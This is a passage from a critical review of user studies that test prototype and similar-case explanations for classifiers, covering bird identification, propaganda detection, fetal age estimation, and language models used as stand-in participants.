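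When the network makes a mistake, picking the correct prediction and guessing the network's output have different right answers. Suppose the network labels a Brewer's sparrow "clay-colored sparrow". A person who finds the explanation for "clay-colored sparrow" the most convincing guesses the output correctly but picks the wrong species. Guessing outputs well therefore shows that people can follow an explanation, but not that they would catch an error.

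Ratings have no right answer, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. For example, *PiPS* (2026) reports a survey with 26 valid responses, in which people rated the quality of prototype explanations for a network that outlines objects in images.

### Accepting predictions and picking the correct one

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 participants each and 950 in total. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two heat-map methods. Grad-CAM marks the regions that raised a trained network's class score, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

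The studies hid the names of the species, because a participant who knows what a cardinal looks like could otherwise ignore the explanation. They also simplified the displays after pilot studies. ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source photographs, similarity maps, scores and weights, but participants saw mainly the matched regions. ProtoTree can take up to ten steps, so participants saw the network's decisions for all but the last two. They made those two themselves, which led to one of four species. The studies would hardly have been feasible without these simplifications, but participants could no longer see how much each match counted.

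In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and stated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows the results for birds as percentages.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
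| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

The difference between the first two columns is the better measure of whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones, because somebody who accepted everything would score 100 in both. ProtoPNet has the largest difference, but it is too small to be of much use. If the network labelled 80 out of 100 photographs correctly, a person would accept about 59 correct and 11 wrong labels at these rates. About 85 per cent of the accepted labels would be correct, up from 80 per cent of all labels. The person would also reject about 31 labels, of which 21 were correct.

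Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. However, no group in their studies judged predictions without an explanation, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. The studies therefore cannot establish that the explanations caused this trust, since participants may have expected the software to be right.

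The second task showed four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and participants picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants were right in 71.2 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM, 54.5 with ProtoPNet, 45.6 with BagNet and 33.8 with ProtoTree. These figures cover only photographs that the networks had labelled correctly. Because the true species was also the network's output, the 54.5 per cent for ProtoPNet can't show whether participants recognised the species or merely followed the network.

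The HIVE studies also tested the two heat-map methods on wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM, participants picked the true species only 26.4 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. They were right 53.6 per cent of the time when asked which species the network had chosen. The heat maps contained information about the network's choice, but this did not help people see that the choice was wrong. The studies include no such comparison for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

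Participants seem to have done poorly with ProtoTree because they had trouble judging whether a part in the photograph matched the prototype, not because they could not follow the tree. They answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple example tree correctly. But when they had to mark the first step of ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with, they judged the prediction correctly in 52.8 per cent of cases, no better than chance.

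Participants rated their understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after learning how well they had done. They still wanted explanations, even though these had hardly helped them to find errors. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk use, such as driving.

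### Whether matched regions look alike

The HIVE participants also rated how similar the matched regions looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Kim and colleagues treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because the best match has rank 1, but neither value was statistically significant. They conclude that people's judgments of similarity differ from the network's.

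The evidence for this is weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, correspond to only ten data points, probably one for each of the ten displayed prototypes. With so few points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant. A correlation of −0.52 would indicate moderate agreement if it held up in a larger sample, so the result is better described as inconclusive.

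Davoodi and colleagues studied similarity on a larger scale. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a set of seven classes of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. For comparison, they included ACE, a method that groups similar image segments but doesn't classify anything. They outlined the areas with high values on the similarity map instead of drawing boxes, because a box can include part of the bird even when the map marks only the background. Participants had to pass a qualification test without a mistake, and two of every ten questions in the main experiments were attention checks.

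In the first experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different methods and selected the one that showed a relevant, identifying part. They could also select both or neither. In the second, they saw two matches, each a prototype and the region it had matched in a photograph, and selected the match in which the prototype and region were conceptually closer. Again, they could select both or neither. In the third, they guessed which class the network had chosen. The table gives the results in per cent. SPARROW is a version of ProtoPNet with extra training terms for distinct, coherent prototypes.

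| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Outputs guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

The test in the first column is easy to pass. The instructions asked participants to imagine someone pointing at the region and saying that the image shows a bird because of this part. Any clear picture of a beak would pass, even though every bird species has one. An acceptable prototype also doesn't guarantee a good match. Participants accepted nine out of ten ProtoTree prototypes, but judged only about a third of its matches to be similar.

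The figures for similar matches may be somewhat too low. The instructions were to select the closer match, or "both" if both were similar. Some participants may have selected only the better of two good matches, which would count against the other. Even so, only a very large correction would make most of the matches look convincing.

Davoodi and colleagues found one reason for the poor matches while preparing the experiments. On the seven animal classes, TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy with a single prototype per class, although the prototypes hardly resembled the regions they matched. The network classifies a photograph correctly as long as it is closer to the right prototype than to the others. If a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.3 to the fox prototype and 0.2 to every other, the network classifies it correctly, but a person who looks at the fox match sees two regions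 with little in common.

### Guessing the output without looking at the pictures

The last column of the table seems to contradict the one before it. People guessed ProtoPNet's output from the matches 96 per cent of the time, which should be difficult if most of the matches do not look similar.

The explanation showed participants the ten best matches in order, each with a confidence value and a number in place of the class name. The best match had a confidence of 100 per cent, and the others were scaled relative to it. The instructions told participants to look at the class numbers and explained that the AI decides based on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

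Suppose six of the ten matches are labeled class 12, with confidences of 100, 97, 90, 88, 80 and 75. Two are labeled class 40, with confidences of 95 and 78, and two are labeled class 7, with 85 and 74. The totals are 530 for class 12, 173 for class 40 and 159 for class 7. Participants can answer "12" by adding the confidences, or just counting the matches, without looking at the birds.

ProtoPNet decides in roughly the same way, since each confidence is proportional to a similarity score and each prototype counts almost entirely towards its own class. Matches outside the top ten did not make the shortcut fail, because Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs whose label stayed the same without those matches.

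ProtoPool's result supports this reading. Its prototypes belong to several classes, so each match came with three class numbers, and participants could not simply add up the confidences for one class. They guessed only 48.8 per cent of the outputs correctly, 47 points below ProtoPNet. People also judged ProtoPool's matches similar less often than ProtoPNet's, but that gap was only 9 points.

The experiment therefore shows that people can follow the last step of the calculation, in which scores are added up for each class, but not that they understood why any region received its score. It also can't show how much the pictures contributed, because it had no control group that saw the class numbers and confidences without the pictures.

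Davoodi and colleagues have several objections to HIVE. It covered only two prototype networks and one dataset. Participants gave finely graded ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each grade means. The design treated every prototype as understandable by itself, and it used boxes that can mislead. It relied on class labels to judge the explanations, although nothing indicated that participants knew the differences between 200 species. Finally, it grouped the prototypes by class and hid their scores, whereas the network compares an image with all its prototypes and uses the scores to decide.

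The objections to the boxes and the small range of networks are fair. Hiding the scores is harder to criticise, because it forced participants to rely on the pictures. People picked ProtoPNet's class from four options 54.5 per cent of the time when the scores were hidden, and guessed it 96 per cent of the time in the study that showed scores and class numbers. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that most of the success came from the numbers. A complete test needs both displays, because the network uses the scores but a person who sees only the scores cannot notice a bad match.

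### Choosing between the two likeliest classes

It is easy to choose between the right species and an implausible one, but real doubts usually concern the class with the second-highest score. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) therefore asked participants to choose between explanations for the two highest-scoring classes. EPIC is a post-hoc method that illustrates each of a network's final channels with several training images. For each dataset, 60 participants answered 20 questions each. The table lists their success rates alongside figures for other methods, in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

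| Explanation | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 67.9 | not given |
| InfoDisent | 64.7 | 59.3 |
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1 | not given |
| PIP-Net | 60.0 | not given |
| EPIC | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 51.5 | not given |

ProtoPNet's 51.5 per cent was not significantly better than guessing. This is consistent with the 54.5 per cent that HIVE found, because a person who can rule out two of four species but cannot separate the remaining two will be right half the time. ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches for each prototype, did about ten points better than ProtoPNet, as one would expect if several examples make it clearer what a prototype stands for. But the figures come from different groups of participants and different sets of photographs, so small differences in the table mean little.

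In a second EPIC study, participants accepted or rejected single predictions, as in HIVE. On ImageNet, they accepted 63.7 per cent of the correct predictions and 55.3 per cent of the wrong ones. On birds, they accepted 61.1 per cent of the correct predictions and 70.6 per cent of the wrong ones, so they would have done better by reversing their answers. Borycki and colleagues write that people also have trouble rejecting wrong predictions with other methods. The bird result is worse than those in the HIVE studies, where participants accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones with all four methods.

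The same group later replaced the training images with synthetic pictures. To provide prototypes where the training data are confidential, as in hospitals, *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make pictures that strongly activate one channel of the network. In an unpaid online survey, participants rated how similar and coherent the pictures were, looked for the prototypes' features in the photograph, and chose between alternative explanations.

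One question in the ProDG survey offered two explanations, one based on strongly activated classes and the other on random classes. On ImageNet, participants chose the first 73 per cent of the time, which the ProDG paper compares with 57 per cent for EPIC and 59 per cent for InfoDisent. The comparison is unfair to the older methods because their participants had to choose between the two most likely classes, such as two kinds of snake, whereas a random class could be something as different as a teapot. Participants in the ProDG survey did less well on birds, where even a random class is another kind of bird.

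Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. ProDG had an average rank of 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20, where 1 is best. These averages are close, and the paper is inconsistent about which differences are significant. It reports that the gap of 0.10 between ProDG and InfoDisent is significant but the gap of 0.35 between ProDG and EPIC is not, although the same threshold applies to both. Participants could not see the model's decision process, so their rankings reflect which explanation they found most convincing.

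### Sorting prototypes and finding them in new photographs

People can also judge whether a prototype stands for the same thing each time it is used, without needing to know about species. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), participants first decided whether a prototype's patches were inconsistent. If they thought so, they sorted the patches into two concepts.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, measured consistency as a percentage. Their network, ProtoFM, adds a small trainable part to a large pretrained image model that stays fixed. For each prototype, they drew 50 random photographs in which it had contributed to the prediction and calculated the share that belonged to the most common category, such as "breast" or "beak". The average over 77 prototypes was 86 per cent, and 17 prototypes scored 100 per cent.

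The test is demanding because the photographs are drawn at random, whereas most displays show only the patches that match a prototype best, which look most alike. Sorting also showed that one prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as signatures, and another mostly to people. This may be a fault, because text should have nothing to do with the species.

But a consistent prototype can still fail to show what decided the label. On FunnyBirds, the collection of computer-drawn birds, PIP-Net's prototypes had the highest possible consistency score but scored zero on a test of whether explanations identify the parts that distinguish one class from another. Turbé and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on human judgment alone. If a prototype always marks a wing, people will find it clear, even when the beak distinguishes the two species.

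In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict where a prototype would appear next. DisParQ learns part concepts without class labels and assigns every location in an image to exactly one of them. The study compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, a method that takes its concepts from a model trained on images and text. Each of the 120 participants answered 42 questions without being told which method a prototype came from.

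In half of the questions, participants rated consistency from 1 to 5. In the other half, they saw a set of patches for one prototype and a new photograph with four marked regions, and chose the region that the prototype corresponded to, or "none of the above". The right answer was the region where the model had located the prototype. The table gives success rates in per cent. PartImageNet is a collection of images of animals, vehicles and other objects with outlined parts.

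| Method | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

With all three methods, people scored well above the 25 per cent that Pardyl and colleagues use as the rate for guessing. The fifth option makes the real guessing rate even lower. So people can often learn from a few examples what a prototype responds to, at least well enough to point to the right region.

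The ratings did not predict how well participants could locate the prototypes. On birds, participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as clearly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but they located both about equally well. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, yet they found the right region 16 percentage points more often with DisParQ than with PIP-Net. Studies of whether people can use a prototype should therefore have them use it, because ratings of how clear it looks can give a different result.

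People can find the region the network matched without knowing why it matched. If the four regions are a head, a wing, a tail and a foot, they only need to recognise that the prototype shows feet. They would pass this test with the webbed-feet prototype, even though it had mostly matched the colour red. To test whether people know the reason, the researchers could show them several feet that differ in colour and shape and ask which one the network would match best.

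### Choosing a task for people who do not know birds

Lay people can see that two patches show the same body part, or that a prototype lies on a branch, but they cannot know whether a red crown is enough to identify a red-bellied woodpecker. Sorting patches and finding prototypes suit them because the answer depends on what they can see. Accepting or rejecting a prediction suits them less because, with the species names hidden, they can only assume that a prediction is more likely to be right when the regions look more alike. Networks often match regions that look quite different to people.

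Restricting studies to birds and hiding the names keeps participants from relying on prior knowledge instead of the explanation, but it also removes knowledge that a real user would bring. An ornithologist could notice that the network had matched the right part of the bird but that this part does not distinguish the two species. Kim and colleagues say a better test than theirs would have bird experts choose a tool for their own work.

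Another option is to test people on a subject that everyone knows something about. Most people know that a car should slow down before a sharp bend, whereas few know what a Brewer's sparrow should look like. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study with a program that drives a car in a simple video game. One group of 25 people saw prototypes, which were typical situations from the game, and another 25 saw no explanation. Both groups had to predict what the program would do in familiar and unusual situations. The prototypes helped people foresee failures but did not make them more confident overall. Unlike HIVE, this study had a group without explanations, so the improvement can be credited to the prototypes.

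### Whether people notice wrong proportions

None of these tasks directly measures whether people notice that a network gave its elements the wrong weights. HIVE removed ProtoPNet's scores and weights from the display. Davoodi and colleagues showed confidences, but participants needed them only to find the class with the largest total. The consistency and location tasks concern one prototype at a time, so they don't test whether people can judge the weight of one prototype relative to another.

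A pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Each of the 33 participants saw four displays and answered three questions with each display in each of two tasks. The display for IsoPartFormer, the network that encodes each part of the bird separately, showed the percentage that each part contributed to the prediction. Participants were told to consider whether these percentages made sense for the parts.

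In the first task, participants had to pick the true species from four explanations. They were right 43.4 per cent of the time with IsoPartFormer, 40.4 with Grad-CAM, 39.4 with ProtoViT and 25.3 with PDiscoFormer. IsoPartFormer's lead was statistically significant only over PDiscoFormer. Participants' choices matched IsoPartFormer's prediction in 51.5 per cent of cases, the highest rate of the four.

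In the second task, participants judged whether a prediction was correct. Their score was the average of the share of correct predictions they accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants scored 64.6 per cent with Grad-CAM and only 53.4 per cent with IsoPartFormer. With PDiscoFormer, they accepted 77.6 per cent of the correct predictions and 76.0 per cent of the wrong ones.

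The display with the most faithful percentages was therefore of little help in catching errors. The sample is small, though, and such figures are unstable, as a comparison of Grad-CAM's result with the 52.6 per cent it got on the same measure for birds in HIVE shows. The four displays also differed in much more than the percentages. IsoPartFormer's, for instance, included an example photograph with numbered parts. Nobody asked the participants whether a percentage was too high or too low, so the study can't show whether they paid any attention to the percentages.

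A direct test could keep the photograph and its parts the same and change only the weight given to each part. One group might see a network that bases its decision mainly on a woodpecker's crown and back, and another group a network that gets 83 per cent of its score from the pale belly. If people notice the weights, they should trust the second network less. Lay participants would first have to learn which parts identify the species. Computer-drawn birds would make this easy, because the designers decide which parts distinguish the classes and can teach participants those parts in a few minutes.

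The display would also have to state how much of the decision it leaves out. Turbé and colleagues point out that the prototypes in a typical display often account for less than half of the class score. They propose printing the share of the score that the displayed prototypes cover. If four prototypes contribute 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to a score of 12.5, that share is 40 per cent. Without it, a viewer would naturally conclude that the first prototype supplied 40 per cent of the evidence, because it contributed 2 of the 5 points displayed, when it supplied only 16 per cent of the full score. Their study asked people to judge the consistency of prototypes, so it did not test whether the printed share prevents this mistake.

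## Testing whether similar cases and prototypes improve people's decisions

Some experiments test explanations by measuring how well people make decisions with and without them. For example, researchers can compare a sonographer's estimate of a fetus's age with the true age, whether or not the sonographer understands the software giving advice. This avoids a weakness of asking people to rate explanations, since they may like an explanation that doesn't help them. But the result depends heavily on the comparison group. People who see an explanation usually also see the model's prediction, and the prediction alone may be why they do better.

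### How similar cases change the view of an error

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people handwritten digits with the labels a network had given them. Some participants also saw the three nearest training digits, which a twin system had retrieved. The others saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so everyone had about the same amount to look at. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

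| Average rating | Similar digits shown | Unrelated digits shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first experiment | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong labels, second experiment | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Correct labels, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

In both experiments, showing people similar digits made wrong labels seem slightly more correct to them but had no significant effect on their ratings of correct labels. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three such studies and also concludes that explanations affected only how people viewed errors.

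This shift is in the wrong direction if explanations are meant to expose mistakes, but it is small, and people still clearly rejected the wrong labels. They may also have given higher ratings because the mistakes seemed more understandable, and Ford and colleagues suggest a similar reason. For example, training zeros that look like sixes make it easier to understand why the network misread a "6". A person could then rate the label 2 instead of 1 and still know that it is wrong.

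Showing people similar digits did not change their trust in the system as a whole, but the error rate did. Trust was significantly lower when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong than when 3 per cent were. Oddly, people also rated wrong labels as more correct when there were more of them. The rating was 1.23 with 3 per cent errors and 1.99 with 60 per cent. But the experiment used 30 digits, so 3 per cent was a single error, and the low rating may reflect that one digit more than the error rate.

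Nearly everyone can read digits without help, so these experiments were unlikely to show that similar cases improve people's decisions, though they could show harm. Testing for a benefit requires a task people find difficult.

### Nearest neighbours, heat maps and adjusted prices

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) used two such tasks, one with everyday photographs from ImageNet and one with photographs of dog breeds. It measured the combined accuracy of a person and a classifier working together. Some people saw only the classifier's confidence in its label, while others also saw either a heat map or the three nearest training images.

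On ImageNet, people who saw confidence scores or heat maps were about 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone, but these aids did not bring that benefit on dog breeds. Showing people the three nearest images was among the most effective methods on ImageNet and the most effective on dog breeds, except when the dog photographs had been altered to mislead the classifier. People detected the classifier's mistakes on those altered photographs best with the confidence score alone.

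Nearest images probably have an advantage for dogs because they show people what a breed looks like. A heat map can mark a dog's ears, but someone who does not know the breed cannot tell whether the ears are typical of it. The three labelled photographs would help just as much if they came from an illustrated guide to dog breeds, so their usefulness does not depend on how the network reached its label.

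Zhang and colleagues tested Comparables XAI, the method that adjusts the price of a similar house step by step, with 330 people recruited online. Everyone saw similar cases in one of four displays: alone, with a linear regression, with fixed-rate adjustments, or with stepwise adjustments. Each participant estimated either house prices or salaries by giving a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. The researchers took the midpoint as the person's estimate.

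People with stepwise adjustments made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Errors fell when people saw two cases instead of one, but rose again between three and four. Since no group worked without cases, the study does not show how much the cases themselves helped.

The participants could benefit from the adjustments either by studying each step or by copying the adjusted price, which was also more accurate with this method than with the others. In an earlier study with 25 people who thought aloud, one participant checked only whether the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the system's price. Another became convinced after a few practice cases and felt too lazy to open the detailed table again.

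Some people did question the weights. One of the 25 objected to a salary estimate that gave education a large weight, saying that no employer would look at a degree after 25 years of work. A property professional said that a very large adjustment suggests the two houses are not similar enough. These remarks are anecdotal, but they concern the proportions a person has to judge.

### How much an explanation could add

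A gain of a few percentage points may be nearly all that an explanation could achieve, or only a small part of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how inputs and correct answers go together and always chooses the best option. For a task scored by accuracy, the two main quantities are:

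possible gain = ideal accuracy with the input − ideal accuracy without it

actual gain = people's accuracy with the explanation − people's accuracy without it

The first formula does not include the explanation. A program computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who has both learns nothing more from it. Explanations can help real people, who overlook things in the input that an explanation may highlight.

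Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without an explanation, people achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, or roughly 10 points out of 50. The table shows how much each explanation added to their accuracy.

| Explanation | Gain, percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| heat map of important words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
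| two most similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| randomly highlighted words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Similar reviews helped, but hardly more than random highlighting. The random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive. They may have made people read more attentively or follow the AI's prediction more often. Similar reviews could have worked the same way, so we can't attribute most of their 8-point gain to their content. Comparing similar reviews only with no explanation would not have revealed this.

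Guo and colleagues also estimated that similar reviews and heat maps by themselves contained enough information for 40 to 50 per cent of the possible gain. Much of this information overlapped with what people could already tell. People's own judgments had missed roughly 40 points, and the explanations could supply 10 to 16 of them. The actual gains of 8 and 10 points are therefore less disappointing when compared with this amount than with the full 50. To gain much more, people would have had to get better at reading the reviews they were judging.

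In a second experiment in the reanalysis, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The gains ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Most people can do this task without help, and the explanations contained very little that they had missed, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would probably have made no difference. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out whether they have room to improve.

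Guo and colleagues also calculated the value of explanations for a decision about whether to perform a biopsy. The nearest chest X-ray carried more information about the disease than two common methods of scoring features, but added little to what radiologists had already written in their reports. No doctors took part in the study, and the human decisions came from applying fixed rules to the written reports.

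### When the model is wrong

In the experiment on hotel reviews, similar cases raised accuracy on average. But the same display may help people when the model is right and mislead them when it is wrong, which an average can hide. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) examined the two situations separately in *PROTOTEX*. ProtoTEx is a prototype network that classifies sentences from news articles as propaganda or not. It compares a sentence with 20 learned prototypes and explains its decision by showing the training sentences closest to the most influential prototypes.

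The study collected 540 responses about 20 sentences: five propaganda sentences that the model had recognised, five that it had missed, five harmless sentences that it had classified correctly, and five that it had called propaganda. Participants knew that the model was wrong half the time. Das and colleagues then selected subsets of the responses to calculate how people would do with more or less accurate models.

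| What participants saw | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| the sentence alone | 59 |
| five random training sentences | 44 |
| prediction and five prototype sentences, model always wrong | 26 |
| prediction and five prototype sentences, model right 75 per cent of the time | 67 |
| prediction and five prototype sentences, model always right | 84 |

Das and colleagues conclude that prototype explanations help non-experts recognise propaganda. This is true if the comparison is with random sentences, or if the model is accurate enough. In the study, the model was right half the time, and people with prototypes did worse than people who had only the sentence. In the table, people with prototypes were 26 per cent accurate when the model was wrong and 84 per cent accurate when it was right. If their accuracy rises in a straight line between these figures as the model improves, the model would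 have to be right about 57 per cent of the time for them to match the 59 per cent accuracy of people who had only the sentence.

ProtoTEx is well above that threshold on ordinary news sentences, where its published scores correspond to an accuracy of roughly 79 per cent. But when the model was right 75 per cent of the time, people who saw its prediction and prototypes were right only 67 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying the prediction. Even with the explanation, they rejected too few of the model's errors to make up for the correct answers they overruled.

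Prototype sentences from a model that was always wrong reduced people's accuracy to 38 per cent, even when people did not see its prediction. People who saw prototypes containing propaganda presumably inferred that the new sentence was propaganda too. This effect was much stronger than the change in ratings of misread digits. People who can read a digit themselves have little need for similar cases, but someone unsure what counts as propaganda may use them to decide.

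In a second task, participants predicted the model's decision. They were right 50 per cent of the time with prototype sentences and 43 per cent with random ones, while guessing would give 40 per cent. With prototypes, they did better when the model was right (57 per cent) than when it was wrong (43 per cent). This is consistent with people partly judging the sentence themselves and assuming that the model agreed.

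### Clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

Lay participants may follow bad advice because they know too little to challenge it. According to Ford and Keane (2022), very few studies of explanations consider how much participants know about the subject. Specialists might use similar cases more critically, since they can tell when a comparison makes no medical sense.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested an adapted ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The network estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head, in intervals of about two weeks. To keep the explanation short, the researchers removed prototypes with small weights. Four displayed prototypes then covered 80 per cent of the network's reasoning on average, up from 42 per cent.

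Each clinician estimated the age in 65 images, first alone, then with the network's estimate, and finally with the estimate and the matched prototypes. At least a day passed between stages.

| | Image alone | With estimate | With estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Answers within the network's interval, per cent | 35 | 70 | 73 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

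The network's estimate produced most of the improvement. The further reduction of 1.4 days with prototypes was not statistically significant, and comparing each clinician's own results leads to the same conclusion. The reduction might also have come from practice, because clinicians always saw the prototypes last and no group repeated the task without them. The network alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so even with its help the clinicians did worse than they would have by accepting every estimate.

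To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the network estimates 24 and the sonographer changes the answer to 23, the weight is 3/4. The average was 0.65 with the estimate and 0.71 with prototypes, again not a significant difference. Self-reported trust did not change significantly either, although confidence rose slightly.

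Individual results varied widely around these averages. With prototypes, six clinicians became more accurate and four less accurate, and the changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Agreement with the network rose from 49 to 98 per cent for one clinician and fell from 97 to 69 per cent for another, whose average error grew by 4.4 days. Two others gave answers within the network's interval for every image, with and without prototypes.

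Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful afterwards had usually improved (the correlation between perceived helpfulness and change in error was −0.74), but opinions given afterwards can't help decide who should receive the explanations. In a group of ten, one or two people can also change such a correlation considerably. Nicolson and colleagues mention an earlier study of prescribing decisions in which perceived usefulness was unrelated to how much the explanations influenced doctors.

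Several comments suggest that the clinicians noticed poor matches. One wrote that the boxes and heat maps "often bore no relationship to the test image", and that the network sometimes compared the back of the head when the test image showed a different position. Another could not see why some prototypes came from completely different stages of pregnancy. These objections to the display were sensible, but a poor match did not show whether the estimate was wrong. The network was usually closer to the truth than the clinicians were, so someone who rejects an accurate estimate because its explanation looks poor may end up with a worse answer.

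The clinicians were experts in ultrasound but not in judging age from appearance alone, which nobody is trained to do. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the age on a growth chart. The clinicians' lack of training in this task probably made them rely on the network more than they would in their daily work. Nicolson and colleagues also summarise a study of X-rays in which explanations helped doctors without specialist training in the task but did not significantly improve the specialists' results. In another study they summarise, explanations of incorrect recommendations led to worse choices of antidepressants. Professional knowledge therefore does not reliably protect people from a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer.

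### Language models in place of participants

Many explanation methods are never tested with clinicians, partly because such experiments are slow and expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) propose using multimodal language models, which can process text and images, in place of human participants. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five published user studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation across all models and studies was 0.65.

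The models' scores can rank explanations correctly even if the scores themselves are wrong, as long as the errors are similar for all explanations. Suppose people are right 60 per cent of the time with similar cases and 55 per cent with heat maps. If a language model scores 20 points higher than people with both, similar cases still rank first. If it scores 20 points higher with similar cases but 27 points higher with heat maps, its scores are 80 and 82 per cent, and the order is reversed. Kenny and colleagues show that the order stays correct when the difference between the two errors is smaller than the difference between the two human averages.

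That condition is hard to meet in this field because explanations differ so little. In the hotel-review experiment, the results for heat maps, similar reviews and random highlighting were only three percentage points apart. A language model could rank them reliably only if its error were almost the same for all three.

Only one of the five studies compares nearest cases with another kind of explanation of a classifier's predictions. In the original study, people used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They did best with nearest cases, second best without AI advice, and worst with feature importance scores. All 14 models' results correlated positively with this order, with an average correlation of 0.67, but only four models reproduced it exactly.

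With just three conditions, a positive correlation is weak evidence. Three of the six possible orders, including the correct one, have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct order, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would get a positive result half the time. All 14 models got a positive result, which is better than chance would suggest, but they were trained on similar text, so their results are not independent. The condition without advice also lacked the AI's prediction, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

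The same original study had a second task, identifying people's professions from short biographies. Kenny and colleagues left it out of their main results because the language models were already very accurate without help. That was reasonable, but the problem is a general one, because explanations help people by supplying what they do not know or fail to notice, and a language model may not have the same gaps. A model's strength alone does not determine how closely it matches people, since GPT-5 mini agreed better with the human rankings overall (0.88) than the newer GPT-5.5 (0.71) or Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61).

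Kenny and colleagues intend the method to supplement user studies. It could, for example, help researchers find confusing instructions or drop an obviously weak display before recruiting participants. It is not yet a substitute for showing people image prototypes, which none of the five studies used. In the studies of predictions, the models received the cases as lists of values, so the studies did not test whether models can recognize that two patches of a photograph look alike. The method also ranks average results, which would have concealed the most important finding about the clinicians, that the same prototypes helped some of them and harmed others. Asking one model the same question many times produces varied answers, but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may not match the differences between people.

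### Better decisions without better judgment of the reasons

Suppose a person can identify 60 per cent of birds without help and a network can identify 80 per cent. If an explanation persuades the person to accept every label, their accuracy rises to 80 per cent, even though they have not judged any of the network's reasons. A meaningless explanation would have the same effect if it were equally persuasive. The clinician whose agreement with the network rose to 98 per cent reduced their average error by 7.1 days. This benefit is real, but following a more accurate network would produce it whether or not the network's prototypes were sensible.

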